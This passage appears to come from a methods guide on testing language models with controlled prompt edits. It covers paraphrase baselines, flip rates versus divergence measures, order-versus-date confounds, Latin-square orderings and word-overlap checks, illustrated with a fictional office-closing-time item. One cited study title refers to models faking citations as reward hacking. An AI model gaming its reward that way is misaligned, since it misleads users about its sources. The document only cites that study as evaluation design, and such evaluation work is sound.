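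Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a benchmark paper that had concluded that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice more than they influence doctors'. They used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient can manage at home. They edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the gender words, removing them, adding uncertain words like "maybe", or adding colourful ones like "really". Testing each edit on each question with two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only five showed a larger effect than a paraphrase. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a detectably larger effect than a paraphrase.

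### Three baselines

The harmless comparison can take several forms, and each removes a different explanation.

| Baseline | What the tester does | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Runs the unchanged prompt again | Randomness in the model's answers |
| Fixed sentence | Adds the same irrelevant sentence to every prompt | Sensitivity to a small disturbance |
| Matched paraphrase | Rewords as much text as the cue edit changed, keeping the meaning | Sensitivity to rewording of that size |

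*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that with one answer per prompt, a tester can't tell the effect of a prompt from chance, so repeated sampling is necessary. But a change larger than resampling produces could still come from rewording alone. When Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than resampling did, but only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Part of that drop may come from differences between the two tests. The resampling test compared the shares of ten sampled answers, while the paraphrase test used the model's probabilities for two of its five measures and a majority vote over three answers for the other three.

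Other tasks also show much more variation from rewording than from resampling. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 over ten runs with the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction.

Yang and colleagues put the fixed sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." before each patient description. Colourful language flipped more of the smaller model's answers about managing at home than this sentence did, by 26 percentage points, but it flipped only 17 points more than a paraphrase did. The comparison with the sentence is unfair because the colourful edits typically changed over half of the text, and larger edits flipped more answers even when they were harmless. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens (words or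 pieces of words) flipped 6% of the answers to the same question, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

To match the size of the edits, the team measured the share of tokens that each cue edit changed. They then had GPT-5.2 reword the original, in up to 50 attempts, until the share it changed was within half a percentage point of that figure. This worked for 196 of the 200 gender edits, but for edits that changed more than a fifth of the text, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close enough. The rest changed too little, which makes the baseline easier to beat, and the only edit that beat it, colourful language, was one of these larger edits. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because half of the paraphrases for that edit reached at least 97% of their target.

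Two edits can change the same number of tokens but change the meaning by different amounts. In one description, a 28-year-old woman gets a "somewhat intense" ache in her arms when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly", but a doctor might reasonably read "fairly intense" as a slightly worse symptom. It therefore makes sense to put the harmless edit in the same place as the cue edit where possible, such as the header of the office notice, and away from the facts that decide the answer.

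A paraphrase is also a poor comparison for an edit that adds or removes information, since such an edit changes the length of the prompt. Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, studied questions that a model had answered wrongly from a set of retrieved passages. Adding the missing passages corrected 32.8% of 600 failures. In a separate sample of 382 failures, adding the missing passages corrected 22.3 percentage points more than adding the same number of irrelevant passages in the same positions. Because the samples differ, the gap between the two figures does not cleanly estimate the effect of the extra text alone. To control for answer length, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) pairs a request for citations with a request for an equally long answer that never mentions sources, because a longer answer has more room for citations anyway.

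### How far the answers move, and in which direction

The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the answer changes between two variants. It is easy to understand and works with any model, but it misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. If a tester records only the time to which the model assigns the higher probability, a shift in probability counts only when it crosses 50%.

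| Chance of "6 p.m." | Does the answer flip? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 85% | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 52% → 48% | Yes | 0.001 | −0.16 |

The first row is an example from Yang and colleagues. The model's odds for "6 p.m." drop from 19 to 1 to less than 6 to 1, but the flip rate doesn't include this change because the answer stays the same. In the second row, the odds barely change, but the answer switches, so it counts as a full flip.

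*Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Write P for the probabilities before the edit, Q for those after it, and M for their average. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. In the first row, M is 90% for "6 p.m." and 10% for "5 p.m.". The sum for P is 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10), or 0.024. The sum for Q is 0.018, and half of each gives 0.021.

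In simulations by Yang and colleagues, this measure detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. Its advantage was greatest on a question to which the model said yes in 99 cases out of 100, which left hardly any flips to count. However, the measure requires the model's probabilities, which the providers of some models, including Claude, do not release. For those models, a tester can run each prompt many times and use the share of each answer instead, but this costs more and adds noise.

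Neither measure has a direction. Suppose that a tester changes the header on 200 items like the office question, and separately paraphrases them, with these invented results:

| Edit | "6 p.m." to "5 p.m." | "5 p.m." to "6 p.m." | Flip rate | Net change in "6 p.m." answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Official notice" becomes "Visitor comment" | 12% | 3% | 15% | −9 points |
| Paraphrase | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 0 points |

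The header and the paraphrase each flipped 30 items, so flip rate doesn't distinguish the header's effect from that of any rewording. But the header flipped 24 items one way and six the other, while the paraphrase flipped 15 each way.

A *signed regression coefficient* captures the direction. The tester codes an edit as +1 if it should raise the chance of an answer and −1 if it should lower it, then finds the slope that best fits

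change in log-odds = coefficient × code + error

With these codes, the slope is the average of each change multiplied by its code. For example, giving the "6 p.m." note an official header might raise its log-odds by 0.6 and 0.2 on two items, and removing the header might change the log-odds by −0.4 and −0.8 on two others. The slope is then (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 4, or 0.5. The tester measures each change from the harmlessly paraphrased prompt.

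Yang and colleagues applied this to 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They asked Qwen3-32B which of the two jobs each person had. The coefficient for gender was about −0.49, which means that turning a man's biography into a woman's divided the odds of "professor" by about 1.6. This coefficient is the full gap between the two versions, unlike Fitch's half-effects. Yet swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, which makes the model look almost unbiased. The answers rarely changed because the log-odds usually favored one profession strongly, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies. A shift of about 0.5 would change the answer only when the log-odds were already close to zero.

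### When an edit does not beat its baseline

A null result in such a comparison means the tester could not distinguish the cue's effect from that of rewording with those items and that measure, not that the cue has no effect. With 100 patient descriptions, a modest effect can easily go undetected. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning also inflate the baseline, and Yang and colleagues point out that this makes their test harder to pass.

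The choice of measure matters just as much. The MedQA comparison used flip rates and divergence, so it could have missed a gender swap that consistently pushed women towards one kind of diagnosis.

The same doubt applies to their analysis of DiscrimEval, in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 scenarios. Changing a person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" on the larger Llama model by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. None of the 14 demographic changes had a larger effect than the paraphrases. However, all of these tests ignore direction, and the 1.00 average is a net increase. If the paraphrases raised the log-odds in some scenarios and lowered them in others, the two kinds of edit could move individual answers equally far while only the change of race shifted the average.

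Paraphrases can also push answers in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated an older experiment on whether GPT-2 Large would deny patients pain medication, comparing 28 pairs of demographic groups and making a set of paraphrases for each pair. In 18 of the 28 sets, rewording alone shifted the average chance of denial, even after correction for the number of tests. A tester who claims that a cue shifts answers in one direction therefore also needs to measure the average signed shift from paraphrases, rather than assume it is zero.

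A model that changes one diagnosis in seven when someone swaps the gender words gives patients inconsistent answers, even if the test finds no effect beyond that of other rewordings. The baseline helps to identify the cause, and so the remedy, because training a model to ignore gender won't help much if any rewording has the same effect.

Two control edits show whether the comparison works, one that must change the answer and one that should not. For the first, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases on the smaller model and 96% on the larger one, far above the baseline. For the second, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect, and the fifth only just crossed the usual threshold. For the office question, the first edit could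 exchange the two times, and the second could rename the bank next door.

### Writing the variants

Templates give a tester the most control over wording. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tests whether models that compare two responses are affected by labels about who wrote them. Every label sentence uses the same template, punctuation and capitalization, and each pair of labels appears both ways round. Free paraphrase, in which a person or a model rewrites the passage, gives more natural and varied text but makes it harder to identify what changed.

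A template can also produce sentences that people rarely write. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) filled templates such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" with different groups and asked models to rate the sentiment. Many of the models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the group was white. The researchers suspect this is an artefact. American writers seldom mention that someone is white, so "a White cartoonist" is unusual text, and a model may handle unusual text worse. If they are right, two versions of a sentence that name different races also differ in how common their wording is. A matched paraphrase wouldn't reveal this, because it controls for how much the wording changes, not for how unusual the new wording is.

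"Official notice" and "Unofficial notice" are close in wording, but people rarely head a message "Unofficial notice". "Visitor comment" is more natural but shares fewer words with "Official notice". A tester therefore has to choose between a smaller change and a more natural phrase. Using several wordings for each level of authority makes that choice less important.

Results from a single wording can be badly misleading. *Read and Ignore* (2026) put AI agents into simulated public-service settings and recorded what they did. In the education setting, a Qwen model stated in 60% of runs under the original prompt that it needed an instruction. It did so in no runs under one rewording and in every run under another. With ten runs per prompt, the 60% is rough, but the difference between zero and ten out of ten is too large to be luck. Research on models' internal workings has the same problem.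 *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the components found responsible for a task with one template are not always the same with paraphrases.

For the office question, the official level could include "Official notice", "Statement from the Facilities Department" and "Posted by building management", and the unofficial level could include the same number of versions. If the effect appears under every wording, authority is a much better explanation than any one phrase. Ideally, different people write the versions, so that they don't all share one person's habits. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses 12 independently written prompts that press a model to abandon a correct answer. If a tester can use only one wording, the conclusion should be limited to that wording, as in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026). Its appendix reproduces every prompt exactly,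 and digital fingerprints show that they match the ones used in the experiment.

To stop the model from answering from memory, a tester can invent the people, places and organisations, as Saynova and colleagues did with names. The Mill Street office is fictional, but there are many Mill Streets, so a rarer name would be better, and the tester should search for it first. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generated names from the letter patterns of real ones and removed any that matched databases, word lists or web searches, but this could not guarantee that a name never occurred in a model's training data. The sound of an invented name can also suggest an answer, so each name should appear equally often with each answer.

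Replacing names in a longer text takes more work. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made fictional versions of 100 Wikipedia introductions, each with 12 questions. They wrote rules to keep every version coherent. For example, if a text mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up, and events must stay in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, rules and questions, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed correction, and the annotation took about 200 hours.

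Fictional items were harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% on the real versions to 92.3% on the fictional ones, and the largest drop for any model on one type of question was 15.7 points. When the models got a fictional reasoning question wrong, they gave the answer to the real version only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so they were not simply reciting real facts. These errors suggest that much of the gap between real and fictional versions comes from unfamiliar text being harder to reason about, whereas *SynthWorlds* (2025) treats the gap as a measure of what stored knowledge contributes. In a battery, all the variants of an item should be fictional, so that the difficulty of unfamiliar text is the same in every cell. Replacing only some of the names is worse than replacing them all, because accuracy in MemoReason fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose towards half, then partly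 recovered as the text became wholly fictional.

### Checking that only the intended text changed

A script can do much of the checking. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) needed pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the model had earlier answered yes or no. A script confirmed that each of 3,600 pairs differed in exactly one token and was identical up to that point. When an edit is longer than a token, a second model can judge whether it changed only what it was meant to change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a model that accepts an edit only if it replaces a single value and leaves the rest of the statement alone. It would reject a change from "48" to "48 of her closest friends", because that adds information.

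Edited variants can also differ from the original outside the text that the tester meant to change. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, altered biological datasets to see whether AI agents would follow the changed evidence. During development, one agent discovered an alteration from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. The researchers then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program so that no version carried traces of editing. In a prompt, the trace might be a double space or a different style of apostrophe that appears only in the edited variants. The tester can avoid this by generating the original from the template too.

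Zhang and Li also used a statistic chosen in advance to check that each dataset supported its intended answer. Of 22 benchmark questions that such a statistic could settle, they dropped four because even the original data did not support the official answer. The equivalent check for the office question is to have someone answer each variant from the notes alone before any model is tested on it.

People are still needed to judge meaning, and they need specific instructions because raters can apply different standards to "Do these mean the same?" *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) instructed raters to reject a paraphrase if it flipped a negation, changed a number or a name, reversed a comparison, or turned "may" into "must" or the like, but not for differences in style or word order. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) required several model judges to all accept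 a paraphrase, then had five people rate about 1,250 pairs as a check. Agreement exceeded 92% on all four datasets.

Edits meant to change the meaning are harder to get right. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether programs that write peer reviews notice when a paper's claims no longer follow from its results. They had a language model introduce one flaw into each copy of a paper. In one case, it lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 and left the conclusion unchanged. For comparison, they made harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British or moving tables to the end.

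Three postgraduate researchers rated 92 of the flawed versions. They judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's reasoning as intended, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. If one edit in ten does nothing, a real effect will look about a tenth smaller than it is. The one in five edits that were not minimal are a bigger problem, because they may have changed something else as well, which can create an effect unrelated to the flaw.

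The ratings are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.57 on minimality but only 0.20 on whether the edit damaged the reasoning. For a yes-or-no judgement, 0.20 means agreeing about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The 90.2%, which concerns the most important property, is therefore less reliable than it looks. A tester who gets such a result should rewrite the instructions or make the edits more obvious before running any models.

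None of the 12 review programs reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits. To check that their method could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered its score, and the method easily detected that reaction. But the reaction was more than ten times as strong as any real program's, so the method could still have missed a weak one. The programs also ran on models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, and newer models may do better.

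## Does the model follow what comes last or what is dated latest?

In the office prompt, the note that gives 6 p.m. comes last and has the later date. To separate the effect of order from the effect of date, the tester first writes both notes from one template, so that only the date and the closing time differ.

> *Notice, 4 March.* The Mill Street office closes at 5 p.m.
>
> *Notice, 2 November.* The Mill Street office closes at 6 p.m.

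The tester then tries every combination of position and date for the 6 p.m. notice. The last row of the table gives the chance of "6 p.m." for a model that follows both cues, assuming that last place moves the model's lean 0.5 nats towards a notice and the later date moves it 1 nat. First place and the earlier date are assumed to move it away by the same amounts.

| What the model follows | 6 p.m. last, later date | 6 p.m. first, later date | 6 p.m. last, earlier date | 6 p.m. first, earlier date |
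|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Date only | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Both | 82% | 62% | 38% | 18% |

The values in the last row are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 nats. The two cells with 6 p.m. last average 0.5 and the two with 6 p.m. first average −0.5, so the gap due to order is 1 nat. The same calculation for date gives 2 nats. A model that follows only the date would have the same most likely answers as this row, so a tester who records one answer per prompt could easily miss the influence of order.

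### Why chronological documents confound the two

Logs, minutes and medical records usually run from oldest to newest, so they supply only the first and last columns of the table, where the notice with the later date also comes last. Those columns differ by 3 nats, the sum of the date gap and the order gap, but a model that followed only order or only date could produce the same figure. An email thread with the newest message on top supplies only the middle columns, which differ by 1 nat, the date gap minus the order gap. If the two gaps were equal, the middle columns would not differ and the model would appear to ignore both cues.

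Shuffling a real chronicle doesn't fully separate position from date, because phrases like "the new hours" or "as before" depend on what came earlier. Each passage in the battery therefore has to make sense on its own.

Some models mistake the order of events in the text for the order in which they happened. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) independently varied the order in which a story narrated its events and the order in which a list presented them. When the list contradicted the true chronology, Gemini correctly identified which event came first only 23.2% to 37.5% of the time, regardless of the order the story used. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) independently varied text order and event time in tests of 13 models. Some models followed event time almost completely, while text order shifted the results of others by about 40 percentage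 points.

### Changing the date and nothing else

Search systems often use a language model as a *reranker*, which sorts the passages that a simpler search has found. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a publication date alone would change the sorting. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two collections of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They then put an artificial date, such as "Published on: 2025/01/01", before every passage and had the models rank the list again. The mean publication year of the top ten rose for every model, by between 0.82 years for Qwen2.5-72B and 4.78 years for Llama 3 8B, and one passage moved 95 places.

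Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models favour newer text, but their way of assigning dates weakens the evidence. They gave the passage that a model had ranked first the year 1926, the second 1927, and so on to 2025 for the 100th. The top ten therefore started with the ten oldest dates, so any change in its membership, for whatever reason, would raise its mean year. Likewise, the bottom ten could only become older. Since one place equals one year, a shift of 4.78 years means that the average original rank of the top ten went from 5.5 to about 10.3. A random shuffle would have produced a shift of 45 years, and a complete reversal 90. Some of the 4.78 years may come from adding a line to each passage, whatever it said, or from ranking the list a second time. The paper reports no comparison with a neutral line or with a second ranking without dates.

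Their other experiment has a similar weakness. Four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. Between 8.9% and 25.2% of the choices switched, depending on the model. Switches could only go to the newer date, because the researchers never gave that date to the passage the model already preferred. If a model switched in 25% of pairs with these dates and in 10% with the dates exchanged, the 10% would be switches away from the newer date. That would suggest that much of the 25% also came from instability in the model's choices, not a preference for newer dates.

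Assigning dates to passages at random separates the effect of the date from the effect of the text. Random dates have no systematic connection with a passage's quality, length, topic or original rank, so over many passages, those with new dates and those with old dates differ on average only in the date. With real dates, a passage from 2025 usually also contains different facts from one written in 1980. Swapping the dates within a pair of passages is better still, because each text then appears with both dates. The dates also have to be plausible, because a model may react to the oddity of a passage about smartphones dated 1926.

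*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa et al., 2026) tested prompts containing an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page. The older version might name an ice hockey player's former team, and the newer one the player's current team. The question asked about a date by which both versions existed, so the newer one was the better guide. Each version kept its text and its own timestamp. The researchers changed only the "collection date", the day someone fetched the copy, which doesn't affect how current the text is. They gave one version the date in the question and the other the following day, then swapped the two dates. They ran both presentation orders and averaged the results.

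Five open models answered correctly 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less often on 595 pages when the older version of the page had the question's date. Telling the models not to select by collection date barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points on a separate set of 128 pages. The drops were larger with invented records, so the models were not just repeating remembered answers.

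These models, however, were mainly drawn to a date that matched or was close to the question's date, not to the latest date. The older version attracted them when its collection date was the *earlier* of the two. When the two dates were the question's date and the day before it, the older version had the later date instead, and accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points. When both dates were months after the question, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points. A test of preference for later dates therefore has to control how close each date is to the question's date, or it will confound the two preferences.

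The newest models in the experiment did much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages, too little to distinguish from zero. Reasoning may partly explain this, since letting Qwen3.5-35B think before answering cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points.

### When the newer fact is in the model's memory

A model can also give an older fact when the prompt contains no passages. For example, its training text may include both a company's former head and the successor. If the model answers with the former head, it may not have learned the successor's name, or it may have learned both names and still give the older one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in four small open models, using 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of government, chief executives and head coaches.

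They asked about each office twice, first with a plain question of the form "Who is the chief executive of this company?" and then with a version that began "As of" and a date in the successor's term. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two names. They then kept only the records in which the successor's name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a probability of about 5% per token) after the dated question.

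| Plain question favours | Dated question favours | Successor passes the filter | How the researchers treat the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older name | Newer name | Yes | The model knows the newer fact but prefers the older one |
| Older name | Older name | Yes | Retained, but not a conflict |
| Newer name | Either | Yes | Retained, but not a conflict |
| Either | Either | No | The model does not know the newer fact |

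Each model favoured the older name in 53% to 54% of all records when asked the plain question. Only 4.1% to 10.3% of the records that passed the filter were conflicts, meaning that they met the test for the model knowing the newer fact but preferring the older one. Llama 3.1 8B had 596 conflicts, about one in eight of the records where it favoured the older name.

Putting a date in front of the plain question restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. This is less surprising because the researchers defined a conflict as a record where another dated question favoured the newer name. The comparison with an undated instruction is more informative. Asking for the current, most up-to-date fact restored it in only 15% to 42% of conflicts, so these models responded much better to a specific date than to a request for current information.

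The filter is also lenient. A name could pass because it is common or because the person is famous for something else. Moving the threshold slightly up or down did not change the order of the models, but some names above it may still not reflect knowledge of the succession. A tester who uses real offices instead of invented ones can first ask the plain and dated questions without passages, then analyse the known and unknown facts separately.

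### What recent experiments find about position

Much of the research on presentation order goes back to *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu and colleagues (2024) placed the document containing the answer at different positions in a list of documents. Models of the time used that document best when it was near the beginning or end of the list.

In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) used 800 questions from the same dataset and put the key document in each of ten positions among nine irrelevant ones. A small Transformer, the usual type of language model, scored 5.2 percentage points higher with the key document first than in the middle, and 7.5 points higher with it last. Two state-space models, which carry earlier text forward in a running internal state, scored higher only with it last. Two other Transformers and a hybrid of the two types scored 4.1 to 7.6 points higher with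 it first.

The prompt's layout mattered as much as the type of model. On a subset of 200 questions, another template cut the Transformer's first-place advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. Repeating the question before and after the documents gave a state-space model a 10.3-point advantage it had not had before.

The effect of position also depends on prompt length. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured the length of each prompt as a share of the *context window*, the most text a model can take in at once. Up to about half of the window, models did best when the relevant text was at either end. In longer prompts, the advantage of coming first faded, but the advantage of coming last remained. This may explain why some researchers using prompts of around 100,000 tokens could not reproduce *Lost in the Middle*. The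 finding also means that a tester can learn little from two short office notices about how a model treats position in a long file.

Position can matter less in real retrieval systems than in these experiments. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the effect can become marginal there because misleading passages also occupy the favoured positions.

Finding one answer among irrelevant documents is a different task from choosing between two answers that disagree. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models lists in which a value changed repeatedly and asked for the latest one. The wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one when there were few updates, but came from much further back when there were many. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier information disrupted recall of later information more than the reverse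 in all 39 models it tested.

A model that gives an old value in such a test may have failed to find the new one, rather than judged the old one more credible. A separate control question can help to tell these apart, such as asking what time the November notice gives in the office item. Veseli and colleagues paired their reasoning questions with simple retrieval questions like this, and most of the position effect in reasoning disappeared when they looked only at cases where retrieval had succeeded.

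In multiple-choice tests, an option's position influences models more when they are uncertain. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose among four answers to legal questions without seeing the questions. It chose the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. By contrast, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when frontier models could see the law school admission questions, shuffling the options changed only 0.5% to 6.2% of their answers and did not significantly change their accuracy.

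The direction of position bias also varies. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models on questions about videos and found that the models chose the last option too rarely in 21 of 22 comparisons. Very easy items can hide such preferences. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only when a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A set of tests for order effects therefore needs some items where the passages support their answers about equally well.

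### Ordering more than two passages

With two passages, running both orders is enough. Four passages have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million, so testers usually run only some of them. The table shows three ways to order passages A, B, C and D.

| Prompt | Full reversal | Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | D C B A | B C D A | B C A D |
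| 3 | – | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | – | D A B C | D A C B |

Full reversal puts every pair of passages in both orders, but B and C never leave the middle. If the model neglects the middle, B and C will look less persuasive than A and D. Rotation fixes this by moving the first passage to the end for each new prompt, so every passage occupies every position once. *GYROval* (2026) points out that this takes only as many prompts as there are options.

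Rotation still puts A directly before B in three of the four prompts, and never puts B directly before A. If A makes the model doubt whatever comes right after it, the model will doubt B more than the other passages. The Williams square also avoids this problem, because each of the 12 possible neighbouring pairs, such as A then B or B then A, occurs exactly once. Every passage also comes before every other in exactly two of the four prompts.

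Rotation and the Williams square are both *Latin squares*, in which each passage appears once in every row and once in every column. With an odd number of passages, it generally takes two squares to make each passage immediately follow every other equally often. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams square to present ten approaches to therapy in ten orders.

Dates need to be rotated too. If the four passages carry four different dates, the tester can rotate the dates among them and run each of the four date assignments with each of the four passage orders. In the resulting 16 prompts, every passage has every date in every position exactly once. Using all possible orders and assignments would take 24 × 24 = 576 prompts. If the tester changes order and dates together in only four prompts, the latest date could stay in last place throughout.

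Averages over a rotation should still be read alongside the individual answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model, answered "A" in all four rotations, so it was right only when "heat" came first. Won and colleagues recommend counting locked items like this one. But the content of the options still affected the model's probabilities. "Heat" kept 32% to 44% of the probability in the three orders where the model answered wrongly, and it had the highest average probability over all four orders, whereas counting the answers would give a four-way tie because each option came first once.

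### When the later date should win

Closing times change, so a later notice is usually more reliable about them. If two notices disagree about the year the office opened, which does not change, the later one may be correcting an error, but its date alone is weak evidence for that.

A system that always favours new text will do well on questions about facts that change and badly on questions about facts that do not. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared rerankers on both kinds of question using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top. The basic reranker scored 62.4 on changing facts and 60.9 on unchanging ones. TempRALM, a method that adds a bonus for recent dates, raised the score on changing facts to 77.8 but lowered it on unchanging facts to 40.3. Another method, MRAG, scored 78.4 on changing facts and 59.2 on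 unchanging ones, so a gain on the first need not bring a large loss on the second.

An and colleagues also found that existing rerankers tend to favour outdated passages, which seems to contradict the preference for new text that Fang and colleagues report, but the two experiments changed different things. The outdated passages in FRESCO were real older texts with different content, and many contained a lot of words related to the query. Fang and colleagues changed only the date label. A reranker could respond slightly to a new date and still rank an old passage first because of its text.

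To test whether a model favors the later date only when the date matters, a tester can pair a question whose answer may change over time with one whose answer stays fixed. For example, one item asks when the Mill Street office closes and the other asks what year it opened. Both items use notices of the same form with the same two dates. The tester measures the date gap for each item, as in the first table, and subtracts one from the other. These values are invented.

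| How the model treats dates | Date gap, closing time | Date gap, opening year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 nats | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| Always favours the later one | 2 nats | 2 nats | 0 nats |
| Uses them only for changing facts | 2 nats | 0 nats | 2 nats |

The difference measures how much the effect of the date depends on the kind of fact. Closing times alone cannot distinguish a model that always favours the later date from one that favours it only when the date is relevant. One pair is not enough, because the model may have stronger priors about years than about times. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) provides 4,031 questions labelled by how often their answers change, which could supply topics for both kinds of fact.

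Questions about the past need a third kind of item. If the November notice announces new hours starting that day, the March notice is the better guide to what time the office closed in June. The model should use the latest information that applied on the date in question. When Oh and colleagues had a program select the version of each page by this rule, accuracy on questions about the earlier date was 15.0 to 30.9 percentage points higher than when the model received both versions.

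An error on a question about the past may also come from the search tool rather than the model. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on legal questions whose answers depend on which version of a statute was in force. Models with web search did better on recent law than on older law, probably because the search tool tended to return the current text. The other comparisons found no statistically significant difference. A test of the model's own use of dates has to include both versions of the statute in the prompt.

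## Is the model matching words or meaning?

The official notice in the office prompt repeats "Mill Street", "office" and "close" from the question, while the visitor comment shares none of the question's main words. A model could prefer the notice for that reason alone. To check this, a tester needs a measure of word overlap and passages that repeat the question's words without answering it.

A common measure is the *Jaccard coefficient*, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either of them. Testers usually count only content words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, for example, leave out common words such as "the" and all words of fewer than four letters. "What time does the Mill Street office close?" then becomes *time, Mill, Street, office, close*. The first sentence of the notice, "The Mill Street office closes at 6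 p.m.", becomes *Mill, Street, office, closes*. If "close" and "closes" count as one word, the texts share four words out of five:

Jaccard = 4 / 5 = 0.80

If they count as different words, the texts share three words out of six, and the result is 0.50. Including the notice's second sentence, about the door log, adds eight words and lowers the result from 0.80 to 0.31 (4/13), although the notice still shares the same four words with the question. The *overlap coefficient* depends less on length because it divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the shorter text. For the whole notice, it is 0.80 (4/5). These choices can change which of two passages looks closer to the question, so the tester should make them in advance and keep the passages about equally long.

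Relevant passages usually share more words with the question, because an answer has to mention what the question is about and often uses the same words for it. A model that only matches words will therefore get most ordinary questions right.

Whether two texts share a meaning is harder to measure. A common method is to compare their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from each text, but these also reflect the wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. Models trained to produce embeddings almost always placed the paraphrase closer to the original when the distractor named a different person or thing. They did much worse when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour,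 or a relation, such as who did what to whom. People therefore still have to check whether a passage answers the question.

### Separating the words from the answer

The tester can independently vary whether a sentence gives the closing time and whether it repeats the question's words. The numbers in brackets are Jaccard coefficients.

| | Repeats the question's words | Uses other words |
|---|---|---|
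| **Gives the closing time** | The Mill Street office closes at 6 p.m. (0.80) | Mill Street shuts its doors at 6 p.m. (0.29) |
| **Does not give it** | At 6 p.m. the Mill Street office discussed what time to close its canteen. (0.71) | Mill Street tested its alarm at 6 p.m. (0.29) |

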